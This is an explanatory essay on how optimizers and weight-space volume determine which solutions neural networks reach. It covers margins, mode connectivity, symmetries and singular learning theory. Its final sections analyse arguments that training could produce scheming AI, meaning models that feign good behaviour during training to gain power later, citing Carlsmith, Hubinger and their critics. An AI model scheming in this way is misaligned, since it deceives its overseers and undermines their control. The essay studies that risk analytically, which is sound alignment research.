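The difference can change predictions even for a linear classifier with one training example. Let the input be (1, 2) with label 1, and let the weights start at zero. Gradient descent moves the weights along (1, 2), but Adam with ε = 0 moves both weights equally, along (1, 1). On the new input (3, −2), the classifier trained with gradient descent has a negative output and the one trained with Adam has a positive output, so they predict opposite classes.

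Gronich and Vardi assume that the learning rate decays, that the direction of the weights converges, and that Adam omits the constant ε. They trained small networks to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, and each type of optimizer achieved the largest margin under its own measure of size.

The constant ε in Adam's denominator can change which margin the classifier maximizes. As the classifier improves, its gradients shrink towards zero until ε dominates the denominator. Adam then behaves like gradient descent, which is why earlier work that kept the constant found that Adam maximizes the Euclidean margin.

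Muon has the same problem. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, studied the version used in practice, which divides the gradient by its size plus a constant and then applies a polynomial a fixed number of times. Once the gradient is much smaller than the constant, the polynomial's input is so small that the polynomial is almost linear, and the update is nearly proportional to the gradient. They prove that this version of Muon reaches the same margin solution as gradient descent in linear classification.

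Their example has a single training input, the 2×2 matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal. The ratio of the two diagonal weights should approach 2 for gradient descent and 1 for ideal Muon. In their experiments, Muon's ratio approached 2 with five polynomial rounds and a positive constant. With the constant removed, Muon's standard polynomial gives a ratio between 0.56 and 0.75, which matches neither prediction. Wu and colleagues show that Muon recovers the ideal version's margin if the number of rounds grows slowly during training and the polynomial is suitable.

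These results describe the limit of infinite training. The usual constant in Muon is 10⁻⁷, so a run may stop long before the constant matters. The theorem of Wu and colleagues also does not cover random batches or nonlinear networks. Which margin result is relevant depends on how small the gradients are by the end of the run.

### Choosing an optimizer for its solutions

If optimizers select different solutions, one could choose or design an optimizer to get a particular kind of solution. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*. They argue that researchers judge optimizers too much by speed and should also consider what kind of solution each one finds.

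One of their examples is forgetting. They trained small networks on three versions of a digit recognition task in sequence, each with the pixels in a different order. After the last version, networks trained with Shampoo were more accurate across all three than those trained with stochastic gradient descent or AdamW, a variant of Adam with weight decay. The Shampoo networks also used fewer dimensions to represent the images. In another test, networks learned the digits two at a time. The network trained with Adam did well only on the final pair, while the one trained with Shampoo kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not help.

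Their other example is an optimizer that tends to produce sparse networks. It multiplies each weight's gradient by |w|^β, with β > 0, so weights near zero barely move and training mainly changes the larger ones. Deleting the small weights then has little effect on the outputs. With β = 1, this is the growth law that led to sparse solutions in the diagonal network with a small starting scale. Here the optimizer produces that law directly, but training is slower.

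Pascanu and colleagues discuss two objections. The first is that rewriting the model's weights in another form could achieve the same effect as a new optimizer, so there may be no need to change both. They accept this but consider some preferences easier to build into the optimizer. Developers who fine-tune an existing model often cannot change its architecture, but they can choose how to train it. The second objection is that a model should learn useful properties from data instead of having researchers build them in. They answer that every optimizer already favours some solutions, so it is better to understand that preference and use it deliberately.

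The proposal is more convincing for properties such as sparsity, where one can predict the effect from the update rule, than for behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. In the bright-pixel experiment, which optimizer did better depended on the pixel's brightness, so a designer would have needed to know which feature was stronger in the data before choosing one.

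## Telling real differences between trained networks from relabelling

Even if a theory correctly predicts the function that training reaches, two networks trained to check it will have different weights. For example, their hidden neurons will be in different orders. Testing a prediction about weights therefore requires undoing the symmetries before comparing the networks.

Comparing outputs avoids this problem because symmetries do not change a network's outputs, but it covers only the inputs tested. Comparing weights could in principle cover every input, since two networks whose weights match after relabelling compute the same function.

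### Matching neurons

Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute |x|. Networks A and B do so with different weights:

A(x) = σ(x) + σ(−x)

B(x) = 1.25σ(−0.8x) + 0.8σ(1.25x)

Averaging A and B weight by weight gives 1.125σ(0.1x) + 0.9σ(0.125x). This network outputs 0.225 at x = 1 and 0 at x = −1, while A and B output 1 at both inputs. Its mean squared error on these two inputs is 0.80, compared with zero for A and B.

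The average fails because it combines a neuron that responds to positive inputs with one that responds to negative inputs. Weight matching finds a better pairing. The incoming and outgoing weights of A's neurons are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and those of B's are (−0.8, 1.25) and (1.25, 0.8). In the given order, the dot products of the paired neurons are 0.45 and −0.45, which add up to 0. If B's neurons trade places, both are 2.05 and the total is 4.1. The order with the highest total also brings the two sets of weights closest together. Averaging after the swap gives

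0.9σ(1.125x) + 1.125σ(−0.9x) = 1.0125|x|

and the error falls to 0.00016.

Activation matching pairs neurons that respond similarly to the same inputs. On x = 1 and x = −1, A's first neuron outputs 1 and 0, while B's second neuron outputs 1.25 and 0, so matching them gives the same swap.

The remaining error comes from the rescaling symmetry, and it can be much larger. If B's incoming weights were 10 and −10 and its outgoing weights were 0.1, it would still compute |x|, but averaging its weights with A's would give 3.025|x| even with the neurons in the right order. Rescaling each neuron until its incoming and outgoing weights have equal size removes this error.

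The usual measure of success is the loss barrier, the largest rise in loss along the straight line between the two networks:

max over λ from 0 to 1 of L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − λL(θ_A) − (1 − λ)L(θ_B)

Linear mode connectivity means that this barrier is close to zero.

Weight matching is harder in deep networks because the order of one layer's neurons affects the incoming weights of the next layer. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) proves that finding the best orders for more than two layers of weights is NP-hard, as is guaranteeing a result within a constant factor of the best. Its method finds the best order for one layer while holding the others fixed, moves to another layer, and repeats until nothing changes. This takes seconds to minutes and needs no data, but it can miss the best match. A barrier that remains after matching may therefore mean that the networks differ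 or that the search failed.

### The single-basin conjecture

In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (2021), Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues conjectured that reordering neurons is enough to bring most solutions that stochastic gradient descent reaches in sufficiently wide networks into the same basin of the loss. They set rescaling aside because training tends to balance the weights but makes no ordering more likely than another.

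Entezari and colleagues had mostly indirect evidence for their conjecture. They proved it only for wide networks with one hidden layer and random, untrained weights. Since nobody can search all orderings of the neurons, they compared the barriers between independently trained networks with the barriers between randomly reordered copies of a single network. The barriers were similar across more than 3,000 trained networks. The conjecture predicts this similarity, but other explanations might too, because averaging mismatched neurons can produce a network that performs badly whether or not the originals compute the same function.

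They also measured how barriers depend on architecture before any matching. In networks with one hidden layer, the barrier rose with width until the network could just fit the training data, then fell. Deeper networks had higher barriers. On the CIFAR-10 images, the barrier was 0.31 for a network with two convolutional layers and about 0.90 for the deeper VGG-16 and ResNet-18.

Ainsworth and colleagues tested the conjecture by matching pairs of trained networks. On handwritten digits, the barrier disappeared. On CIFAR-10, it disappeared for a very wide ResNet-20 but not for one of ordinary width. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing the barrier in these experiments required widening ResNet-20 by a factor of 32 and VGG-16 by a factor of 4. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, matching reduced the barrier by 67%.

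Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a network and a pair of solutions that no reordering connects. Ordinary training does not produce these solutions, so the example does not disprove the conjecture, but it shows that connectivity depends on the training procedure as well as the architecture. They also found that networks they could connect late in training could not be connected earlier. They think the conjecture is practically impossible to disprove for realistic networks, because a ResNet-50 has about 10^55109 orderings and a failed search rules out very few of them.

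Averaging deep networks can also fail because the averaged network's activations vary too little. Jordan and colleagues (2022) reported this in *REPAIR* and called it variance collapse. If two matched neurons have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, their average has only 75% of that variance. Ten such layers in a row without normalization would leave about 6%. Rescaling the averaged network's activations reduces the problem, so part of the barrier comes from averaging rather than from a difference between the networks.

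*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the conjecture. In the weak version, every pair of networks can be connected by some reordering, but a network may need a different order for each partner. In the strong version, each network has one order that works with all the others at once. The single-basin picture requires the strong version, but successfully matching pairs supports only the weak one.

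In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu studied two-layer ReLU networks trained to imitate another network. They found that even after the neurons are reordered to match, the loss barrier between trained networks follows a double-descent curve as width grows.

Theory explains why reordering helps in one simple case, a linear network W₂W₁x with square matrices that must compute an invertible function. Its solutions form two separate sets, one where the determinant of W₁ is positive and one where it is negative. Any path between the sets must pass through a determinant of zero, where the network loses information and cannot fit the data. Swapping two hidden neurons changes the sign of the determinant. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that such a reordering allows solutions from the two sets to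 be joined, although the path may be curved.

### Rotations in transformers

Reordering neurons cannot undo the continuous symmetries of transformers, such as rotations of the vectors passed between blocks and invertible linear transformations inside attention heads. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) presents a matching method that accounts for these symmetries.

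They match attention heads by comparing the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O, which the invertible matrices leave unchanged, and reorder the neurons of each feed-forward layer as before. For the vectors between blocks, they look for the single rotation or reflection that brings the two models' weights closest together. The exact solution comes from multiplying the two sets of weights, taking the singular value decomposition of the result, and setting every singular value to 1, as Muon does with its averaged gradients. An optional last stage adjusts all the transformations by gradient descent to lower the loss of models near the middle of the line.

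They tested the method on small image transformers and on two six-layer GPT-2-style language models trained from scratch on books. The table gives the loss barriers on test data.

| Matching method | Images, CIFAR-10 | Images, CIFAR-100 | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weights, with rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
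| Learned, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last stage hardly changed the order of the neurons and heads. Nearly all its improvement came from small corrections to the rotation, so the barriers that remained after weight matching were largely due to an imprecise rotation. The language models still had a barrier of 0.41, which could reflect a real difference between them or a symmetry that the search did not fully undo.

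Theus and colleagues also tried soft matchings, which blend several neurons instead of pairing them one to one. These improved the averaged models but don't preserve the function exactly, so they work better for merging models than for testing whether two models are the same.

*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) likewise says that linear connectivity typically fails between raw weights but often appears once one accounts for symmetries. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) calls the symmetries of mixtures of experts relatively underexplored.

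### Low loss without equal behaviour

Two networks can have a barrier of zero between them and still behave differently, because low loss along a line constrains outputs only on the data used to compute the loss. In the earlier two-weight model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, every point on the line between the solutions (1, 2) and (5, 0) fits the training example, so the barrier is zero, but the two solutions give different outputs on new inputs.

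Ainsworth and colleagues' own results show that the network's function changes along a low-loss line. On handwritten digits, the network halfway between two matched networks had a lower test loss than either. If all three had computed the same function, their losses would have been equal.

Ito and colleagues found an even clearer reason for caution when they averaged very wide networks without any matching and lost little accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the averaged VGG-11 was 1.3 percentage points less accurate than the originals, and the averaged ResNet-20 was 2.7 points less. With weight matching, the drops were larger, at 7.0 and 5.1 points, though results varied considerably between pairs. Averaging did distort the networks' confidence, and the loss barrier approached zero only after the researchers rescaled the outputs to correct for this.

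Their explanation is that the averaged network acts as an ensemble, a combination of both originals. Suppose the first layer of the average outputs half the sum of the originals' activations, ½(z_A + z_B). The second layer multiplies this by ½(W_A + W_B), which gives

¼(W_A z_A + W_B z_B + W_A z_B + W_B z_A)

The last two terms mix one network's weights with the other's activations. In wide networks with low-rank weights, these terms are small, so the averaged network performs both computations side by side, and its output is proportional to the sum of the two original networks' outputs. When Ito and colleagues weakened weight decay, the rank of the weights rose and this effect disappeared.

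An ensemble can be accurate even if its members disagree. If one network outputs 3 and another outputs −1 on an unfamiliar input, their average is 1, and the disagreement does not appear in the loss on ordinary data. So a low barrier between two very wide networks is weak evidence that they are relabelled copies of each other.

### Classifiers that follow different rules

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja, Bansal and colleagues looked for real differences between copies of the same pretrained language model, BERT, after fine-tuning them to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The fine-tuning runs differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer.

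All the copies did similarly well on ordinary test sentences. The researchers then tested them on sentence pairs that share the same words but differ in meaning. "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat". A classifier that only checks for shared words accepts both inferences.

They compared the five classifiers that did best on such pairs with the five that did worst. On ordinary test data, barriers were large between the two groups and much smaller within each group. The researchers then measured the highest barrier on any segment of the line between every two classifiers, and grouped those with low values together. The larger cluster mostly used rules that depend on sentence structure, and the smaller one treated sentences as unordered sets of words. A classifier's cluster predicted its performance on the special pairs much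 better than the sharpness of its minimum did.

Classifiers near the middle of a cluster stayed there as training continued, but some near the boundary moved to the larger cluster. Similar clusters appeared among classifiers that judge whether two questions have the same meaning.

Relabelling probably doesn't explain these clusters. When Juneja and colleagues applied Ainsworth and colleagues' matching method within attention heads, it left every neuron in place, presumably because the classifiers had inherited their neuron order from the same pretrained model. They acknowledge that the method could have missed a better order. The clusters also differed somewhat in accuracy on ordinary sentences, which may partly explain the barriers.

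In this experiment, ordinary data were enough to reveal clusters of networks that behave differently on other data. Only the special sentence pairs showed which rule each cluster followed.

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained two image classifiers to differ. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both models' performance unaffected. One classifier was trained on CIFAR-10 pictures that each contained a small box whose position indicated the correct label, and the other on pictures without the box. When they moved the box at random, the first classifier's accuracy fell substantially and the second's did not change.

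The researchers easily found a curved path of low loss between the two classifiers, but no straight one, even after matching neurons by their activations. Along the curved path, the model changes from using the box to using the picture, so a curved path between two networks is almost no evidence that they behave similarly.

Lubana and colleagues conclude that two models must use different mechanisms if no straight low-loss path connects them after one accounts for symmetries. Applying this test requires finding the right symmetry. Networks of ordinary width often have barriers between them after matching, even when nobody planted a shortcut in their data, and one cannot tell from the barrier alone whether the networks really differ or the matching failed. A straight low-loss path does not prove that two models use similar mechanisms, as the two-weight model shows.

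Their result also suggests a limit to fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model often remains linearly connected to the original, and in their experiments fine-tuning on clean data could leave a classifier dependent on the shortcut. They therefore designed a method that moves the model to weights with no straight low-loss path back to the original. On several synthetic datasets, the method reduced reliance on the shortcut more than other recent methods did.

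### One function with many hidden representations

Another way to compare networks is by their hidden activations. Each network has a table, called a representational similarity matrix, that contains the dot product of the two lists of activations for each pair of inputs. Reordering the neurons does not change this table, so one can compute the correlation between two networks' tables without matching their neurons.

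Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, show that this comparison can mislead in both directions. They started with XOR, which has four inputs, (±1, ±1), and an answer of 1 if the two signs differ and 0 if they match. They trained 1,000 networks with two ReLU neurons from random starting weights, and 296 fitted the data almost perfectly. When they removed differences due to neuron order and rescaling, these 296 fell into six clusters of 25 to 88 networks.

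The six types form two families. The simplest member of each has the formula

f(x₁, x₂) = (|x₂ − x₁| − 1)/√2

f(x₁, x₂) = (1 − |x₁ + x₂|)/√2

where a positive output means class 1. Both are right on all four training inputs. At (0, 0), however, the first outputs −0.71 and the second 0.71, so they predict opposite classes. The three types within a family draw the same boundary between the classes and differ only in how confident they are far from the training data. At the level of predicted classes, the six solutions are therefore only two.

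Reordering the neurons cannot remove the difference between the families. The outgoing weights are all 1 in the first network above and all −1 in the second, so they average to 0 however the neurons are paired. The output biases also cancel. The network halfway between the two therefore outputs 0 everywhere, and the loss rises from 0.40 to 0.69.

Theiss and colleagues added neurons that do not affect the output to construct wider networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices. The matrices of networks from opposite families are also nearly uncorrelated. This seems to reflect their difference in function, but the low correlation alone does not establish that difference.

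In the network σ(x) + σ(−x), for example, the hidden activations are (1, 0) at x = 1 and (0, 1) at x = −1, so their dot product is 0. Adding a third neuron that always outputs 5 and has an outgoing weight of zero leaves the function unchanged, but the activations become (1, 0, 5) and (0, 1, 5), which point in almost the same direction. Adding, duplicating and rescaling neurons in this way can also make networks with different functions look alike. With enough neurons and suitable test inputs, the correlation with any chosen reference matrix can come arbitrarily close to 1 or −1, whatever function the network computes.

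Theiss and colleagues make the geometry unique again by considering only the networks with the smallest sum of squared weights, including hidden biases, among all networks of a given width connected by symmetries. A neuron with zero outgoing weight adds to this sum without contributing to the function, so its incoming weights must also be zero when the sum is smallest. For a ReLU neuron that does contribute, let a be the size of its incoming weights and c the size of its outgoing weights. Rescaling keeps the product β = ac fixed, and a² + c² is smallest when a² = c² = β. The neuron's contribution to the similarity matrix is proportional to a², and therefore to β, which also measures how strongly it contributes to the function.

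One ambiguity can remain, because the neurons σ(z) and σ(−z) switch on at opposite sides of the same boundary, and several ways of splitting the computation between them may give equally small networks. Theiss and colleagues prove that only one split is possible if a certain set of matrices is linearly independent. Each boundary has one matrix, formed by multiplying the combined outgoing weights of its neurons by their shared incoming direction. If the network is also wide enough for that split, all the smallest networks have the same similarity matrix, and adding neurons does not change it. All six XOR solutions meet these conditions.

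The theorem does not establish that training reaches the smallest network. Weight decay pushes training towards that network by penalizing the same sum of squares, but gradient noise can push the weights on the two sides of a neuron towards unequal sizes. For networks with one hidden layer, one can impose the condition after training by removing neurons that have no effect, merging duplicates and rescaling the rest. The results do not extend to deep networks, where symmetries can span several layers.

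## Ranking solutions by volume in weight space, and the argument about scheming

Most of the predictions so far come from tracking the weights from a known starting point. A rival approach is to rank solutions by how much of weight space each occupies, regardless of the path. If training worked like a random search that stops at the first setting with a low enough loss, solutions with more volume would turn up more often, and one could rank them without solving any equations of motion. The best-known arguments that AI systems might feign good behaviour during training also depend on how common different kinds of solution are, although these arguments are usually based on counts of goals instead of volumes.

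### The learning coefficient

An exact solution can have zero volume, so one measures the volume of all settings whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the minimum. Levine gives two examples. For the loss w², with w between −1 and 1, the settings with loss at most ε form an interval of length 2√ε. For the loss a²b², with a and b each between −1 and 1, the loss is zero wherever a or b is zero, and the near-optimal settings form a cross around the two axes with area 2√ε(2 + log(1/ε)). The table also includes the loss a² + b², which has two weights and a single minimum.

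| Loss | Best settings | Share of the region with loss below 0.0001 | Share with loss below 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | One point on a line | 1% | 0.1% |
| a² + b² | One point in a square | 0.008% | 0.00008% |
| a²b² | Two crossing lines | 5.6% | 0.79% |

If the loss is an analytic function of the weights (one that equals its own power series near every point), the volume takes the form

volume(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

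as ε shrinks. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is its multiplicity. Halving the tolerance divides the volume by about 2^λ. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, therefore describe λ as the number of bits needed to specify a setting that is half again closer to the best one.

When d weights have a single best setting and the loss curves upward in every direction from it, λ = d/2, so a² + b² has λ = 1. Both w² and a²b² have λ = 1/2, although a²b² has twice as many weights. The loss a²b² is zero on the lines a = 0 and b = 0, and their crossing adds only the logarithm, so m = 2.

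Sumio Watanabe built singular learning theory around this number. The theory deals with models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. Researchers can also define λ for the neighbourhood of a single solution. To estimate it for a trained network, they run noisy gradient descent around the final weights, with a penalty for moving too far away, and record the rise in average loss, which is smaller when λ is lower.

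### How symmetry enlarges the volume

In the network uvx with loss ½(uv − 1)², the near-optimal settings form a strip around the curve uv = 1. The strip's width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2, whereas two weights with a single best setting would have λ = 1. Each continuous symmetry direction lowers λ by 1/2 because moving along it never raises the loss. The small transformer block described earlier has 640 weights and 56 such directions, so its λ is at most 292 instead of 320.

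That reduction is the same for every solution at typical weights, so it cancels in a comparison of two solutions. Reordering the neurons does not distinguish them either. With 16 distinct neurons, every solution has 16! copies, which multiplies its volume by the same constant and does not change λ.

Solutions rank differently because some have degeneracy that others lack. Levine's example is a column of zeros in one weight matrix, which leaves the corresponding row of the previous matrix free to vary. In the transformer block, each SwiGLU neuron has 16 incoming and 8 outgoing weights. If a solution uses the neuron, and the one rescaling is the only way to vary its weights without affecting the output, the neuron adds 11.5 to λ. If the solution does not use it, the outgoing weights must stay near zero but the incoming ones can take any values, and the neuron adds at most 4. A solution that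 leaves more neurons unused therefore tends to have a lower λ, which makes it simpler by the measure used in singular learning theory.

Two solutions that compute the same function can also have different coefficients. Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, study this for Turing machines, idealized computers that follow a table of instructions. They let the machine misread its instructions with some probability, which embeds the separate programs in a continuous space. A program that corrects errors as it runs still gives the right output after many misreadings. This puts an upper bound on its λ, so a program with a low λ isn't necessarily short.

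The coefficient also depends on the data. The earlier model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, trained only on the input (1, 2), has λ = 1/2 at every solution, although the solutions give different outputs on other inputs. A large volume of weights with low loss on the training distribution can therefore include several different behaviours.

### A trade between fit and volume

Volume provably matters in Bayesian learning, which doesn't use gradients. Bayesian learning starts from a probability distribution over the weights, called the prior, and multiplies the probability of each setting of the weights by how well that setting predicted the examples. Rescaling the result gives the posterior.

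After n examples, a setting with average loss L receives the factor e^(−nL). Near a given solution, settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n therefore hardly count, and the rest have a volume of about n^(−λ). The total weight of the region is roughly e^(−nL) · n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is the free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

The region with the lowest free energy has the highest probability. Watanabe proved the free energy formula for large n, with a smaller correction that depends on m. His proof assumes, among other conditions, that the loss is analytic. He also proved that the expected error on new data from the same source is about λ/n if the model can represent the true distribution exactly.

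Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.01 and λ = 5, while solution B fits perfectly but has λ = 15.

| Examples n | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44.5 | 103.6 | About 5 × 10²⁵ to 1 for A |
| 8,000 | 124.9 | 134.8 | About 19,000 to 1 for A |
| 9,118 | 136.8 | 136.8 | Even |
| 10,000 | 146.1 | 138.2 | About 2,700 to 1 for B |

At the crossing point, n/log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss, which is 10/0.01 = 1,000. The odds change abruptly there because they depend exponentially on the free energies. The table makes the crossing look more certain than it is, since the formula leaves out terms that do not grow with n. If those terms differed by 5 between A and B, the crossing would move by about 560 examples.

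Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that with too few examples, a simple but misaligned solution can have most of the probability even if the data specify the intended behaviour perfectly. More data solves this problem only if the misaligned solution fits worse. If A and B both had zero loss, the odds for A would be about n¹⁰ and would keep growing.

### Whether gradient descent follows the volume

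No one has proved that gradient descent reaches solutions in proportion to their posterior probability, and there are reasons to doubt it. Gradient flow stays on the surface defined by its conserved quantities, while the posterior spreads along whole orbits. Gradient noise only partly removes this restriction, and it also biases training toward some solutions. The volume depends on the architecture, the data and the prior but not on the optimizer, yet the nine optimizers in Singh's matrix experiment reached solutions of very different rank. Levine adds that the local λ is defined only at a minimum, but deep linear networks pause at saddle points, where some directions lead downhill.

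The main evidence in favour comes from random sampling. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, describes a hypothesis that Chris Mingard and collaborators explored in a series of papers. They suggested in 2020 that, at least in some settings, stochastic gradient descent finds roughly the same solutions as drawing random initial weights until a draw performs as well on the training data as a trained network does. Carlsmith treats their results as weak evidence that the order in which training builds a network matters little.

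Other evidence comes from the order in which solutions appear. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a transformer experiment in which training first approached a general solution with a lower estimated λ and later moved to a memorizing solution with a higher one. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free energy formula to agents that learn from rewards, replacing the loss with regret, the reward an agent misses compared with the best possible policy. The paper's theorem assumes that no run can earn more than the best expected reward from its starting position, which holds, for example, if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy.

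They tested the prediction on a simulated mouse looking for cheese in an 11×11 grid. In 40% of the episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest its position was random. During training, the agent first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner and collected cheese on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. Over 25 runs, the average estimate of λ was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. If training had stopped in the second phase, the agent would have looked like the coin-collecting agent that learned to move right.

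A trade-off between fit and complexity predicts this, but volume is not the only possible cause. As the low-rank results showed, gradient flow from small weights also learns simple solutions before complex ones, because different components grow at different rates.

### Steering the choice through the data

A stronger test is to change the volumes deliberately and see whether training then finds a different solution. Wang and Murfet did this with the bracket task of Li and colleagues, in which a counting rule and a nesting rule both fit every training string. They took networks that had already learned one of the rules and estimated how λ near each network would respond to giving each training string more weight. They call this response a susceptibility. Patterning is the reverse calculation, which solves for the change in the data that would produce a desired change in the network.

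Two kinds of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. The calculation predicted that adding them would raise λ for the nesting rule and so favour counting. "Almost equal" strings have two extra brackets of one kind, and adding them was expected to raise λ for the counting rule. Both rules label all of these strings false, so adding them gives the network no direct evidence about which rule to use.

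The researchers trained 100 new networks on each dataset and tested them on strings for which the rules disagree.

| Training data | Mean accuracy by the nesting rule |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With more almost nested strings | 0.4% |
| With more almost equal strings | 49.7% |

Both changes shifted the networks in the intended direction, and the first worked as designed, eliminating the nesting rule altogether. The second, which used almost equal strings, was meant to raise λ for counting but instead lowered it for both rules, and more for nesting. The method therefore predicted the direction of the second result but not the mechanism, perhaps because it assumes very small changes to the data.

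The experiment also cannot fully separate volume from speed. A string that ends with two extra closing brackets is good practice for counting, so it may simply help networks learn to count sooner. Wang and Murfet say that the link between the posterior and gradient descent remains a hypothesis, and they present their results as further evidence for it.

In another experiment, they trained a language model with three million weights and changed how much certain words counted in the loss. These words mostly completed phrases that had appeared earlier in the text. Ignoring them almost entirely prevented the model from forming induction heads, the attention heads that copy what followed an earlier occurrence of a phrase. Counting them four times made these heads form earlier and often produced three instead of one or two. This confirms that the method found the relevant words. It is weaker evidence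 about volume, because one would expect a model to lose a skill when training stops rewarding it.

### Counting goals

Scheming, in Carlsmith's sense, means performing well in training as a way to gain power later. A model can do this only if it understands that it is in training, has a goal that extends beyond the period over which training rewards it, and can advance that goal by performing well. A schemer and an honest model could have the same training loss, so predicting which one training produces requires something other than the loss.

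According to the counting argument, an honest model needs a fairly specific goal. If training rewards an agent for collecting gold coins in each episode, the agent must value that or something very close to it. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness over all of time, because any such goal would give it a reason to perform well for now. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore get high reward, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

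Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not fully accept it, because it depends on every well-performing model being equally likely. A process can reliably produce a rare outcome, as factories do when they build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not a car. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which he argues only that there are many ways to become a schemer, so scheming deserves substantial probability unless there is a strong reason to rule it out. He admits that this version is informal. Overall, he estimated about a 25% chance of scheming in goal-directed models that are capable of it and trained with standard methods.

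Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized the argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They note that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot generalize. Of the functions that fit the training examples, far more fail on new examples than succeed, yet trained networks usually succeed. A count of functions or goals does not measure how much of weight space leads to each one.

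This is a good objection to the strict version. One answer is that Carlsmith already uses "count" loosely to mean a measure over models. On that reading, the objection shows that someone has to supply the measure, but not whether the measure favors schemers. The analogy with generalization is also limited, because ordinary test examples resemble the training data, and a schemer would do well on them too. Success on such examples is evidence against memorization but provides little evidence about which goal produced the right answers.

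The free energy formula shows how much the measure could matter. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every honest one, a number Carlsmith uses for illustration, and every goal has the same constant factor in its volume. If λ is lower by 10 for honest solutions, the posterior favours each of them by a factor of n¹⁰, which exceeds 2¹⁰⁰ once n passes 1,024, a tiny number of examples for a language model. If λ is lower by 10 for schemers, the same factor favours them, and their greater number is hardly needed. Singular learning theory could therefore confirm or refute the premise that schemers occupy more weight space, but this would require comparing λ for the two kinds of solution, which nobody has done.

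### Simpler goals

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2022) gives an argument that does rank models. He divides a model into its knowledge of the world, its method of planning and its goal, and assumes that the first two are equally complex in every candidate. An honest model's goal must either reproduce the training objective or point accurately to the model's own concept of it. A schemer can have whatever long-term goal is simplest so, on this argument, training favours schemers if it favours simple models.

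In a comment on Hubinger's post, RobertKirk objects that a schemer also needs a pointer to the training objective, since it has to work out what training rewards. An honest model could use the same pointer as its goal. Carlsmith makes a similar point and tries to estimate how much simpler a schemer could be. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to point to any of them. Assuming one weight per bit, the simplest schemer would need at most about 50 fewer weights than an honest model. In a model with a trillion weights, that is one part in twenty billion.

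Whether such a saving is negligible depends on why simplicity matters. If simplicity helps only because it frees weights for other uses, saving 50 weights makes no difference. But if training follows the posterior, the absolute difference in λ matters, and 50 fully constrained weights add 25 to λ. With a million examples, that changes the odds by a factor of 10¹⁵⁰. Carlsmith's calculation is therefore less reassuring under the volume hypothesis than it looks.

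The same sensitivity can also count against the argument. A schemer has to reason about when to cooperate and when to defect, and if this takes 51 more weights than the simpler goal saves, the advantage is reversed. Hubinger agrees that the extra reasoning makes schemers slower but doubts that it is practical for developers to select for speed. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantages of the extra reasoning outweigh the benefit of the simpler goal. Existing estimates of λ are too imprecise to settle this. Even in the mouse experiment, their standard deviation between runs was 85 in the last phase, more than three times the difference in λ considered here.

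Hubinger's notion of simplicity also differs from the one λ measures. His is roughly the length of the program needed to rewrite the model's algorithm, and Murfet and Troiani's error-correcting machines show why this length need not track λ. Elliott and colleagues suggest that a dangerous policy could be simple in another way, because acquiring resources is useful in many environments and might take less machinery than a separate strategy for each one. Their experiments do not test this conjecture about λ.

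Carlsmith points out that if training selected the simplest possible long-term goal regardless of the path, a model trained on gold coins might end up with a goal as unrelated as maximizing hydrogen, if that were the simplest to represent. Most accounts of scheming instead describe goals that resemble something from the model's training, which makes sense only if the path matters.

### Whether the path matters

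Hubinger applies his simplicity argument when path dependence is low, meaning that training reaches much the same kind of model whatever route it takes. When path dependence is high, the order in which a model acquires knowledge and goals affects the result, so he compares the routes training could take.

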